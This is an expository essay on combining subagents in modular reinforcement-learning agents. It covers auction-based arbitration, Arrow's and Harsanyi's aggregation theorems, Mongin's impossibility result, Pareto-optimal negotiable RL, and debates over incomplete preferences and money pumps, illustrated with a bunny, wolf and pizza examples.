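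The rule encourages honest bids because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose acting is worth 5 to a subagent. If the highest rival bid is 3, any bid above 3 wins and leaves a gain of 2. If the highest rival bid is 6, the subagent would have to take a loss of 1 to win. In either case, it can't do better than to bid 5.

The payments let subagents that act early benefit from later rewards. In a corridor with a reward only at the far end, the subagent that makes the last move earns that reward, so it will pay to act when the agent is next to the goal. An earlier subagent can therefore earn money by bringing the agent there. Chang and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every subagent to bid the Q-value of its action under the best policy for the whole agent, meaning that no subagent can gain by changing only its own bid. If all the subagents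 bid this way, the highest bidder is always the one whose action is best for the whole agent.

The result depends on how the auctions are set up. A winner receives a payment based on the next auction's highest bid, but the next winner pays only the second-highest. Subagents can therefore bid too much without paying more, which misleads those that act earlier. In one corridor experiment, the subagent for moving away from the goal began to outbid the one for moving towards it. Chang and colleagues prevent this by giving every subagent a duplicate. The two should make the same bid, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal.

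Bad equilibria are also possible. Suppose one subagent's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Duplicating each subagent doesn't by itself rule this out, because one bid of 100 also deters three other subagents that bid 0. Duplication does help if both subagents in each pair use the same bidding rule, because a subagent that bids 100 then faces its duplicate's bid of 100, and the winner has to pay 100.

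In the experiments, subagents with duplicates usually learned to bid close to the true values. They also adapted faster than an undivided learner when the researchers moved the reward from a green goal to a blue one. But the theorem proves only that a good equilibrium exists and doesn't guarantee that learning will reach it. The subagents also saw the full state when they bid, so although the auction decentralises the choice of action, the experiments don't show how encapsulated modules could arrive at the right bids.

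### Parts that work against the whole

In AI alignment research, subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. The taxi that crashes into a wall has this problem. Its navigation subroutine has a goal that usually serves the taxi, and it pursues that goal efficiently in the one situation where the goal conflicts with the taxi's. A weaker learner might never have discovered that crashing scores better than driving on, so improving one part can make the whole agent worse.

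The subagents' relative learning speeds matter too. Suppose the bunny's world contains tall grass where AvoidWolf can't see the wolf. In the open, the arbitrator often turns the bunny back from its food because AvoidWolf reports danger. This doesn't happen in the grass, so the bunny eats more often there, and FindFood learns to give high scores to moves into the grass. FindFood has found a way around AvoidWolf without having any representation of it. AvoidWolf may eventually learn that the grass is dangerous, because the wolf sometimes catches the bunny there. But if FindFood learns much faster, the bunny may die many times first. The guarantee for Q-decomposition doesn't rule this out, because it applies to subagents that see the full state and have finished learning.

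A designer who chooses the subagents' rewards can check that they add up to the reward of the whole agent. This is harder when training produces the parts. A search for a program that performs well may find one that pursues some goal, and that goal need only have led to good results in the situations the search covered. Nobody wrote the goal down, so the designer would have to discover it before checking whether it serves the whole agent.

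## Combining subagents that want different things

Adding up the subagents' scores makes sense if their rewards are parts of one total. But if one programmer wrote FindFood, another wrote AvoidWolf, and a third wants to put both into a bunny, the first two may have used different scales for their rewards. As Doyle explains, an agent's preferences determine its utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. For any numbers $a > 0$ and $b$, an agent that maximises the expected value of $aU + b$ behaves exactly like one that maximises the expected value of $U$. A subagent's scores therefore show which risks it would take for its own goal, but not how much that goal matters compared with another subagent's.

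An arbitrator that adds up scores needs this missing information. In the earlier example of a compromise move, FindFood scored east 0.9, north 0.8 and west 0.1, while AvoidWolf scored them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. North had the highest total. If AvoidWolf's programmer had used a unit one-tenth the size, AvoidWolf's scores would be 1, 8 and 9, and the totals would be 1.9 for east, 8.8 for north and 9.1 for west. The bunny would go west, although neither subagent's preferences have changed.

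### Arrow's theorem applied to subagents

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that no cleverer rule can fully solve this problem. They treated the agent as a society whose members vote on a single action, and applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual preferences. Simpkins and Isbell list the conditions that we would like an arbitrator to meet:

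- Universality: it can handle any set of subagents, whatever their scores.
- Unanimity: if every subagent prefers the same action, it selects that action.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: its ranking of two actions depends only on the subagents' scores for those two. A subagent then can't change the ranking by misreporting its score for a third action.
- Scale invariance: changing the scale of one subagent's scores makes no difference.
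- Non-dictatorship: no subagent gets its way all the time.

If there are three or more actions, no arbitrator meets all five conditions. Arrow's theorem also requires the arbitrator to rank all the actions consistently, so if it puts east above west and west above north, it must also put east above north.

Scale invariance has to cover the zero point as well as the unit. If only the unit could vary and all scores were positive, the arbitrator could multiply the scores instead of adding them. North would win with a product of 0.64, against 0.09 each for east and west, and it would still win if AvoidWolf's scores were ten times larger. But if AvoidWolf's programmer added 10 to every score, the products would be 9.09 for east, 8.64 for north and 1.09 for west, so the bunny would go east, the step that AvoidWolf scores lowest.

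Trying to design an arbitrator for the bunny shows why the conditions conflict. When the arbitrator ranks east against west, independence allows it to use only the scores for those two moves. By changing the zero and the unit of a subagent's scores, we can turn any pair in which east is higher into any other such pair. So the arbitrator can use only which move each subagent prefers, not how strongly.

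Suppose FindFood prefers east to west, AvoidWolf prefers west to east, and the arbitrator sides with FindFood. Now let FindFood rank the moves east, west, north, and let AvoidWolf rank them west, north, east. The arbitrator still puts east above west. Both subagents prefer west to north, so it also puts west above north, and to be consistent it must put east above north. But AvoidWolf prefers north to east, so by independence the arbitrator must side with FindFood whenever the two disagree in this way about east and north. Similar steps cover every other pair of moves, which makes FindFood a dictator.

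If the arbitrator had sided with AvoidWolf about east and west, the same argument would make AvoidWolf the dictator. If it had declared a tie, east would be ranked equal to west, and west above north, so FindFood would again win the disagreement about east and north, and from there all the others, including the one declared a tie. The argument needs a third action to connect the first two. With only two actions and three subagents, a simple majority vote meets every condition.

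Every working design therefore gives something up.

| What the arbitrator does | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Adds up the scores | Scale invariance |
| Stretches each subagent's scores to run from 0 to 1, then adds | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Takes a majority vote on each pair of actions | A consistent ranking |
| Always lets AvoidWolf override FindFood | Non-dictatorship |
| Accepts only subagents whose designers agreed on a scale | Universality |
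| Follows a reward of its own | Non-dictatorship, if the arbitrator counts as a subagent |

Stretching the scores can make the arbitrator's ranking of two moves depend on whether a third is available. In the bunny's case, stretching gives north a total of 1.75 and east a total of 1. But if a wall blocks the way west, north becomes AvoidWolf's best remaining move and FindFood's worst, so north and east tie at 1, although both subagents value them exactly as before. Majority voting can produce a cycle. Suppose a third subagent looks for a mate, and the three rank the moves east-north-west, north-west-east and west-east-north. Two of them prefer east to north, two prefer north to west, and two prefer west to east. An arbitrator that acts only on unanimous preferences avoids the cycle but leaves many pairs of actions unranked.

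*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes older designs that give control to one subagent at a time. One chooses the subagent with the highest score for its favourite action, and another chooses the subagent that would lose most if a different action were taken. Both compare numbers from different subagents, so the choice depends on the units each subagent uses, as it does when their scores are added.

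### Multiplying one module's rewards by ten

In 2019 Simpkins and Isbell tested how much the units matter in practice. They trained one bunny to add up its subagents' scores, as in Q-decomposition, and another with their own design, Arbi-Q. In Arbi-Q, an arbitrator learns by reinforcement which subagent to put in charge in each state, and the bunny takes the action that subagent scores highest. The arbitrator's reward is the score for the bunny as a whole, which is highest for finding food and lowest for meeting the wolf.

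They then multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, to imitate a module written by another programmer. In the summed rewards, a meal is still worth 1.1 more than an uneventful step, but meeting the wolf is now 11 worse instead of 1.1 worse. Looking one step ahead, the bunny previously had good reason to approach food whenever a meal was more likely than meeting the wolf. Now a meal must be more than ten times as likely.

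The bunny that added up scores settled at a lower level of performance than before. The change didn't affect the Arbi-Q bunny, which performed about as well as the adding bunny had with matching units. Its arbitrator chooses between subagents based on what happens when each is in charge, not on their scores, and multiplying a subagent's rewards by ten doesn't change which action it ranks highest. For the same reason, Arbi-Q worked equally well with Sarsa and Q-learning subagents.

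However, the test favoured Arbi-Q, because its arbitrator learned from the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both bunnies. The adding bunny had no access to that score and pursued the total of its modules' rewards, which no longer matched the score after the change. The experiment shows that adding rewards can't correct a mismatch of units, which is a weakness if programmers want to reuse each other's modules.

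Gupta and colleagues later compared the designs using neural networks on three games, including a bunny world in which the predator follows the bunny almost constantly. Arbi-Q was again unaffected by the units, but it learned slowly and settled on poor policies. The bunny ignored the predator when FindFood was in charge and didn't collect food when AvoidWolf was, and it could never choose a compromise like north.

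Their own arbitrator learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each subagent in each state. It multiplies the subagents' scores by these weights, adds them up, takes the action with the highest total and learns from the whole agent's reward. If AvoidWolf's scores are ten times too large, the arbitrator can give AvoidWolf a weight of 0.1 and FindFood a weight of 1, and north again gets the highest total. This design found good policies in all three games, even with badly mismatched units. An undivided learner eventually did about as well but took longer. In the video game Qbert, adding with equal weights did badly even when the subagents' rewards were on comparable scales. The researchers suggest that a subagent's importance in that game varies from one state to another.

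### Whether the arbitrator has become the real agent

Bhat and colleagues had called for a "benevolent dictator" to choose between subagents, and Arbi-Q supplies one. Its arbitrator does much of what we expect of an agent. If a designer changed the arbitrator's reward so that food counted for more, the bunny would take more risks with the same two modules, but changing the units of the modules' rewards would not affect its behavior. The trade-off between food and safety therefore comes from the arbitrator, and the modules are more like skills it can use.

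But this dictator can choose only a module, not a move, so the bunny will never go north in our example even if the arbitrator's own reward favours north. The arbitrator also doesn't know how to reach food or escape the wolf. So it has the bunny's goals, but the modules have most of the bunny's abilities. Gupta and colleagues' arbitrator has more control, because its weights can select an action that no module ranks first.

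Whether either design solves the original problem depends on where the whole agent's reward comes from. Simpkins and Isbell advise programmers to ask why the bunny should eat or avoid wolves at all, and to think of the answer, a long life, as the score in a video game. This is good advice for a designer who knows what the agent is for, but the designer has then supplied the trade-off that the arbitrator was supposed to work out from the subagents' goals. Arrow's theorem concerns an agent that has only its subagents' preferences to go on. Someone torn between a career and a family may have no separate score that determines how much each is worth, and neither design offers a way to find one.

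### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955. He assumed that every individual, and society as a whole, maximises expected utility, and that they all agree on the probabilities. He then added a version of the Pareto condition, which for a modular agent means that if all the subagents are indifferent between two options, the whole is too. It follows that the whole's utility function must have the form

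$$U = \sum_i w_i\,U_i + b$$

where $U_i$ is the utility function of subagent $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. If the whole must also rank one option at least as high as another whenever all the subagents do, none of the weights needs to be negative.

The bunny's scores show why the whole agent has to add up its subagents' utilities. If we treat the scores as utilities, a coin toss between east and west gives each subagent an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose a step south also has a utility of 0.5 for both. Both subagents are then indifferent between going south and tossing the coin, so the whole agent must be indifferent too, and its utility for south must be halfway between its utilities for east and west. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of options, and only a weighted sum meets all of the resulting conditions.

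Harsanyi's condition also counts against some ways of sharing control. If the bunny tosses a coin to decide which subagent takes charge, each subagent's expected utility is 0.5. The compromise, north, would give each of them 0.8, so both would prefer it to the coin toss, even though the toss may look fair.

The theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it shows only that suitable weights exist for a given set of subagents, not which weights are right. If AvoidWolf's utilities become ten times larger, dividing its weight by ten will keep the bunny's behavior the same, but somebody has to know that the weight needs changing. Harsanyi also assumed, without proving it, that the whole has a utility function.

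In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) extend the result to an agent that makes a series of decisions on behalf of several parties. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. When the parties share the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed.

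### What happens when subagents also disagree about the facts

Encapsulated subagents often have different beliefs because each has access to different information. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked how a group with such differences should form its own beliefs and values. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required that the group accept any belief all its members share and that its choices always be Pareto optimal. They proved that under these conditions the group must adopt the beliefs of one member.

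Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, found a similar result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. The version for two individuals, which he gives in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, is the simplest to apply to the bunny. It assumes that:

1. Each subagent and the whole maximise expected utility, each by its own probabilities.
2. How much each of them values an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world produced it.
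3. The subagents' probabilities differ.
4. Their utility functions differ by more than a change of zero and unit, and one isn't simply the reverse of the other.

If the whole must prefer whatever both subagents prefer, it has to copy one subagent's beliefs and utilities. If it must also side with a subagent that has a preference when the other is indifferent, no set of preferences meets both requirements, not even a copy of one subagent's. With more than two subagents, these results hold only if the subagents are diverse enough. For example, if no subagent's utility function is a combination of the others', the whole has to take its beliefs from a single subagent.

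We can see what goes wrong by following Harsanyi's recipe. Suppose that FindFood gives the wolf a 0.2 chance of being near, AvoidWolf gives it a 0.8 chance, and the bunny adds up their expected utilities with equal weights. An outcome then contributes

$$\text{wolf near: } 0.2\,U_F + 0.8\,U_W \qquad\qquad \text{wolf far: } 0.8\,U_F + 0.2\,U_W$$

where $U_F$ and $U_W$ are the outcome's utilities for FindFood and AvoidWolf. The bunny counts AvoidWolf's utility four times as heavily as FindFood's if the wolf is near, and the other way round if it is far. No single utility function for outcomes can do this. The proportions are the same in both states only if the subagents have the same beliefs or one of them has a weight of zero.

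One way to avoid the impossibility is to drop the second assumption and let the value of an outcome depend on the state. Mongin shows that the weighted sum then always works. But we can no longer infer the bunny's beliefs from its choices, since many combinations of probabilities and utilities would explain them. Mongin thinks this abandons too much of the theory. When he adds an assumption that determines the probabilities, a local version of the impossibility result holds again.

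This is a problem for a natural way to build a modular agent, in which each module is the authority on its own subject. The bunny would take its beliefs about the wolf from AvoidWolf and its beliefs about food from FindFood. Its combined beliefs would then normally differ from those of either subagent, and under Mongin's assumptions it would sometimes have to reject an option that both subagents prefer, though that may not be a mistake.

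### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that it needn't be. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back out. For each of them, winning has a utility of 1, not fighting 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. A gentleman who is 85 per cent sure of winning expects

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-5) = 0.10$$

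which is slightly better than not fighting. Each needs to be more than five-sixths sure that he will win, so they can't both be right. Whoever wins, the average of their utilities will be −2. The Pareto condition nevertheless tells society to rank the duel above no duel, since both men prefer it.

Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", since the two men agree only because their opposite wishes and opposite beliefs happen to cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't treat the men's agreement as a reason for the duel, not that their argument shows it should be called off.

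A modular agent can easily get into the same position. Suppose that a tunnel leads either to a meadow with food and a wolf or to a burrow with neither. The meadow has a utility of 1 for FindFood and −2 for AvoidWolf, the burrow has a utility of −2 for FindFood and 1 for AvoidWolf, and staying put is worth 0 to both. If FindFood is 90 per cent sure of the meadow and AvoidWolf is 90 per cent sure of the burrow, each calculates an expected utility of 0.7 for entering. But with equal weights, the average utility of entering is −0.5 wherever the tunnel leads, so the bunny should stay where it is even though both subagents favour entering.

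Gilboa and colleagues therefore limit the Pareto condition to options whose outcomes have probabilities on which everyone agrees. This is enough to make society's utility function a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. More surprisingly, it also makes society's probabilities a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1. The impossibility disappears. (Their theorem alone still allows a dictator or negative weights, which further conditions can exclude.)

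But averaging probabilities uses encapsulated knowledge poorly, as we saw when FindFood's ignorance of the wolf diluted AvoidWolf's information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that even the limited condition can require a choice that everyone would reject after pooling what they know. Suppose that food lies under one of three bushes. FindFood has ruled out the first bush and AvoidWolf the third, and each thinks the two remaining bushes are equally likely. Digging under the second bush is worth 1 to both if the food is there and −2 if it isn't, so each expects −0.5 from digging and prefers not to. Because they agree that the second bush has a probability of one half, the limited condition applies, and the bunny doesn't dig. But together they know enough to conclude that the food is under the second bush.

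*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test. It counts a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone, because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. This rules out the duel, since no shared belief about who will win gives both men a high enough chance. It also rules out the tunnel, because each subagent would need to be more than two-thirds sure of a different destination. But it doesn't help with the bushes, where a shared probability of one half would justify both subagents in not digging.

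More directly, the arbitrator can collect the subagents' evidence, make one forecast from it, and use that forecast to calculate each subagent's expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem then applies, leaving only the weights to choose. The subagents can stay encapsulated, since FindFood only needs to report how good each outcome would be for its own goal. But the arbitrator has to predict the outcomes of every action for the whole agent, which is much of the work the designer divided the agent to avoid.

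### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

When parties can't resolve their disagreement, they may still gain by betting on it. Critch and Russell imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

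A robot with fixed weights can't offer them this deal. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If her share is larger, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is smaller, Bob does. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these divisions, but even then it can't give both Alice and Bob more than 20.

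Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, develop the general rule into a framework for learning agents. At each step, a Pareto-optimal agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{observations so far})\;\mathbb{E}_i[U_i \mid a]$$

Here $w_i$ is the starting weight of party $i$, and $P_i$ is the probability that party $i$ assigned to the agent's observations so far, given the agent's actions. The agent judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. Over time, the party whose beliefs better predict the observations gets more weight. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake.

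Desai and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach a first goal and believed that every move succeeds. The other wanted it to reach a second goal and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards the second goal but turned towards the first after eight successes in a row. The second party had given such a run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first party's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had ruled this out, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

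Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party expected as the agent acted. In the first world, the second party's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned away from that party's goal. They warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. A designer can prevent a subagent from leaving, but there are other reasons to hesitate before using this rule inside a single agent.

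Critch and Russell assume that the owners know one another's beliefs and still disagree, and the rule suits that case. Encapsulated subagents may disagree only because neither has the other's information. The rule also requires every party to assign probabilities to everything the agent observes, and FindFood cannot represent the wolf. A designer could give it a default forecast, but AvoidWolf would predict the wolf's movements better, so the rule would gradually make the bunny care less about food. AvoidWolf's knowledge is a good reason to trust its forecasts about wolves, but it doesn't justify giving its goal more weight.

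The bet on the cake is also a milder version of the duel. It produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob may still be entitled to make the bet, since the cake is theirs and each accepts the risk. The bunny's designer has no such reason to let the bunny's modules bet against each other. The designer could instead use the modules' track records to decide how much to trust their forecasts, and keep the weights on their goals fixed. The bunny would then sometimes go against a preference that all its subagents share, but only when at least one of them would drop that preference if it used the bunny's overall forecast.

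## Whether the whole agent needs a single utility function

If the bunny's arbitrator weights the subagents' utilities and adds them up, the whole bunny has a single utility function, but somebody has to choose the weights. An arbitrator can do without weights if it makes a change only when every subagent prefers it. The whole agent's preferences are then incomplete, because the agent leaves two options unranked whenever its subagents disagree about them. This makes the agent irrational by Doyle's standard, which requires preferences to be complete. But the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes this remark and represents incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions instead of one.

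Leaving two options unranked is different from finding them equally good. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), tells the two apart by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills each will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley says this second person has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

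### A committee that must agree

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), give the example of John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a different pizza from the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David likes anchovy more than either, and John likes it less than either, so as a pair they don't rank it against pepperoni or mushroom. No utility function fits these preferences. If unranked pizzas had equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, even though John and David both prefer pepperoni.

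The traditional test of whether such preferences are irrational is a money pump, a series of choices in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), specifies that the agent knows in advance what choices it will face, so ignorance can't explain the loss. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each trade and end up with its original option and less money. Subagents that vote by majority can produce such a cycle, as the bunny's three subagents did. John and David can't produce one, because every trade they accept raises John's utility, so they never return to a pizza they have given up.

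As Wentworth and Lorell recount, Wentworth argued in 2019 that an agent can therefore be safe from exploitation without having a utility function, and that we can view any such agent as a committee of subagents that each have one. The committee describes the agent's behavior, not its internal workings. An undivided agent might leave the same pairs unranked because it has never compared them, so gaps in an agent's preferences don't show that it has parts.

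### Why a market may have no utility function

Wentworth originally asked what utility function the world's financial markets have. He concluded in 2019 that they have none, because a market's choices depend on its history as well as on what is available now.

This can happen in a small market. Mia spends all her money on apples and Leo spends all his on bananas. Mia has $70, Leo has $30, and each fruit costs a dollar, so together they buy 70 apples and 30 bananas. Later, Leo has $70 and Mia has $30. Apples now cost 90 cents and bananas cost $1.10, so together they buy about 33 apples and 64 bananas.

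The first basket would have cost only $96 at the later prices, and the second about $97 at the earlier prices. The market had $100 each time, so it could have bought the other basket with money to spare. If it had a single utility function for fruit, and more fruit were always better, it would have to prefer each basket to the other. Yet nobody can lead Mia or Leo through a losing cycle of trades, because each has consistent preferences.

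In economics, a "representative agent" is a single agent whose preferences can stand in for a population's. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Yariv and Jackson find that one exists only if the individuals' utility functions meet strong restrictions, and commonly used types don't. But they require the representative's preferences to have the same structure as the individuals', so their result doesn't rule out every kind of utility function for a market.

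Jerison (2023) shows that even when a market behaves like a single consumer, that consumer may prefer situation A to situation B when all the actual consumers prefer B to A. A designer therefore can't infer that a modular agent serves its subagents' goals just because it acts coherently.

### What a contract can add

John and David are safe from cycles but miss some improvements. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza, and someone offers to trade it for an anchovy pizza, which they could later trade for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade, so they keep the mushroom pizza, although both prefer pepperoni.

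Wentworth and Lorell propose that John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his veto on trading anchovy for pepperoni. If the second kind of trade is much more common than the first, this contract could leave David worse off, so the contract can use a random draw to decide which vetoes they give up.

We can work out a fair contract for a simple case. John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. Under the contract, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 2/3, which they settle by a single draw when they sign. Their chances of ending up with each pizza are:

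| Final pizza | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The only change is that some probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Both of them gain, and we can tell this from their rankings alone, without knowing the sizes of their utilities.

The contract also gives the pair a utility function. If David gives up his veto, they rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, they never trade pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, and we can represent this by giving the two pizzas the same utility.

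Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents can make a similar bargain whenever the whole agent prefers one option to another and does not rank a third against either. If no such trio exists, the agent already has a utility function in their sense. They conclude that subagents have an incentive to make contracts until the whole agent's preferences are complete, which reverses Wentworth's earlier view. They add that if a market has no utility function, its traders are missing gains, and somebody could earn a share by arranging the contracts.

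They offer this as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. John and David think about the future when they sign but ignore it when they trade. That would be odd for two people, but it could describe simple modules whose designer plans ahead for them. The argument also assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely. FindFood and AvoidWolf have different information, so they will often disagree, and there may then be no contract that both find attractive. The contract must also be binding, since David will want his veto back once they have an anchovy pizza.

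### How to avoid losses with incomplete preferences

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser must choose a strategy that is worse than another by its own preferences. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences are complete and satisfy three further axioms, but it doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

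That leaves money-pump arguments. Ruth Chang suggested one against incomplete preferences in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. An agent that ranks pizza toppings as John and David jointly do, but picks arbitrarily when two are unranked, might exchange pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. Its preferences permit both trades, yet it ends up with a pizza it likes less than its first.

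Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up pepperoni, it keeps the anchovy pizza. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred mushroom to anchovy.

The policy would cause trouble if the agent turned down pepperoni and then found that every remaining option was worse. Thornley shows that this can't happen to an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would foresee that giving up pepperoni led only to worse options, so it would keep it. An agent without this foresight may lose out, but the fault then lies in its knowledge or reasoning, not necessarily in its preferences.

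Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this idea into a formal rule for choosing plans. At each step the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and follows any that was not previously worse than another of them. The rule adapts one from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which holds that rational preferences don't have to be complete. They only have to avoid cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* likewise argues that an agent can choose rationally over time even if it can't compare, say, a diving holiday with a safari.

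Petersen distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences force on it from losses that they merely permit. When outcomes are certain, no series of trades can force a loss even on an agent that never looks ahead, provided it follows Bradley's rule and has no cycle of the kind he excludes. To avoid losses that its preferences merely permit, the agent has to plan. Petersen proves that his own rule then protects it, even when outcomes are uncertain. For an agent that makes a new plan at each step, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption if the agent works backwards from the end of its decision problem.

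Petersen's rule also prevents the agent from missing out on pepperoni. If someone will certainly offer to exchange anchovy for pepperoni, the rule excludes keeping the mushroom pizza because taking both trades is better. The rule can also exclude keeping mushroom when the offer is uncertain. If the offer comes with probability $r$, taking both trades when possible gives David an expected utility of $3 - r$, compared with 1 for keeping mushroom. John's expected utility is $1 + 2r$, compared with 2 for keeping mushroom. Both prefer to start trading if $r$ is more than one half.

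But the rule doesn't protect each subagent. Once the agent has the anchovy pizza, it may keep it, because anchovy and pepperoni are unranked. John would then have a utility of 1, instead of the 2 he would have had if the agent had kept mushroom. The whole agent has done nothing wrong by its own preferences. Petersen himself notes that a group made of subagents differs from a single agent whose preferences are incomplete. To get John's consent to the first trade, a modular agent needs an arbitrator that can make David accept the second.

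### Where the two sides still disagree

The proposals make different demands on the agent.

| Proposal | Foresight | Memory | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and David's veto | None | Only the current pizza | None |
| Wentworth and Lorell's contract | Chances of future offers, when signing | The terms of the contract | Binding |
| Thornley's policy | All coming trades and the agent's own later choices | Options already turned down | A policy that never goes against a preference |
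| Petersen's rule | Available plans and the chances of events | Which plans were worse earlier | None for an agent that makes new plans as it goes |

In a discussion of Petersen's essay, Wentworth objected that once an agent has picked a plan, it will behave as though its preferences were complete, having filled the gaps all at once instead of gradually. Petersen replied that we can't infer a preference from one arbitrary choice. Suppose an agent can choose A, a slightly better version called A+, or B, and doesn't rank B against either of the others. It might choose B today and A+ tomorrow, so today's choice doesn't show that it prefers B.

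Petersen accepts that an agent may lose some of its freedom to choose arbitrarily when options appear that it had never imagined, but he proves that this loss has a limit. Suppose that the agent's preferences are transitive, and that all the options fall into separate groups, where it can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Then it always remains free to choose between the best options of the different groups.

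I think the pizza example shows how much of this dispute is about what we count as having a utility function.

Suppose David's utilities have weight $w$ and John's have weight $1 - w$. The weighted total is higher for anchovy than for mushroom if $w$ is more than 1/3, and higher for pepperoni than for anchovy if $w$ is less than 2/3. When both give up their vetoes, they act as if $w$ were between 1/3 and 2/3. When David keeps his, they act as if $w$ were exactly 2/3.

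The contract therefore has the same effect as choosing weights. So does following any plan to which no alternative is better for both of them, because Critch and Russell's result for parties with shared beliefs implies that such a plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Petersen is right that the agent's preferences did not require those particular weights, and Wentworth is also right that an observer who saw only the chosen plan could describe it with one utility function. A whole agent can thus avoid waste without starting out with a utility function, though one may fit its eventual behaviour.

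### An objection that doesn't involve trades

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), object to many forms of incompleteness on different grounds. Their subject is which outcomes are better, for people or overall. They rely on two principles:

- One lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. They call this negative dominance.
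- A lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. This is a form of the Pareto condition.

A case with two holidays shows how these can conflict. Suppose that diving and a safari are unranked for both Mia and Leo, and that an extra $10 doesn't change this. In the first lottery, a coin toss sends one of them diving and the other on safari. In the second, a coin toss sends both diving or both on safari, and each also gets $10. Each has the same chance of either holiday in both lotteries, but the extra $10 gives both of them better prospects in the second, so the second is better by the Pareto condition.

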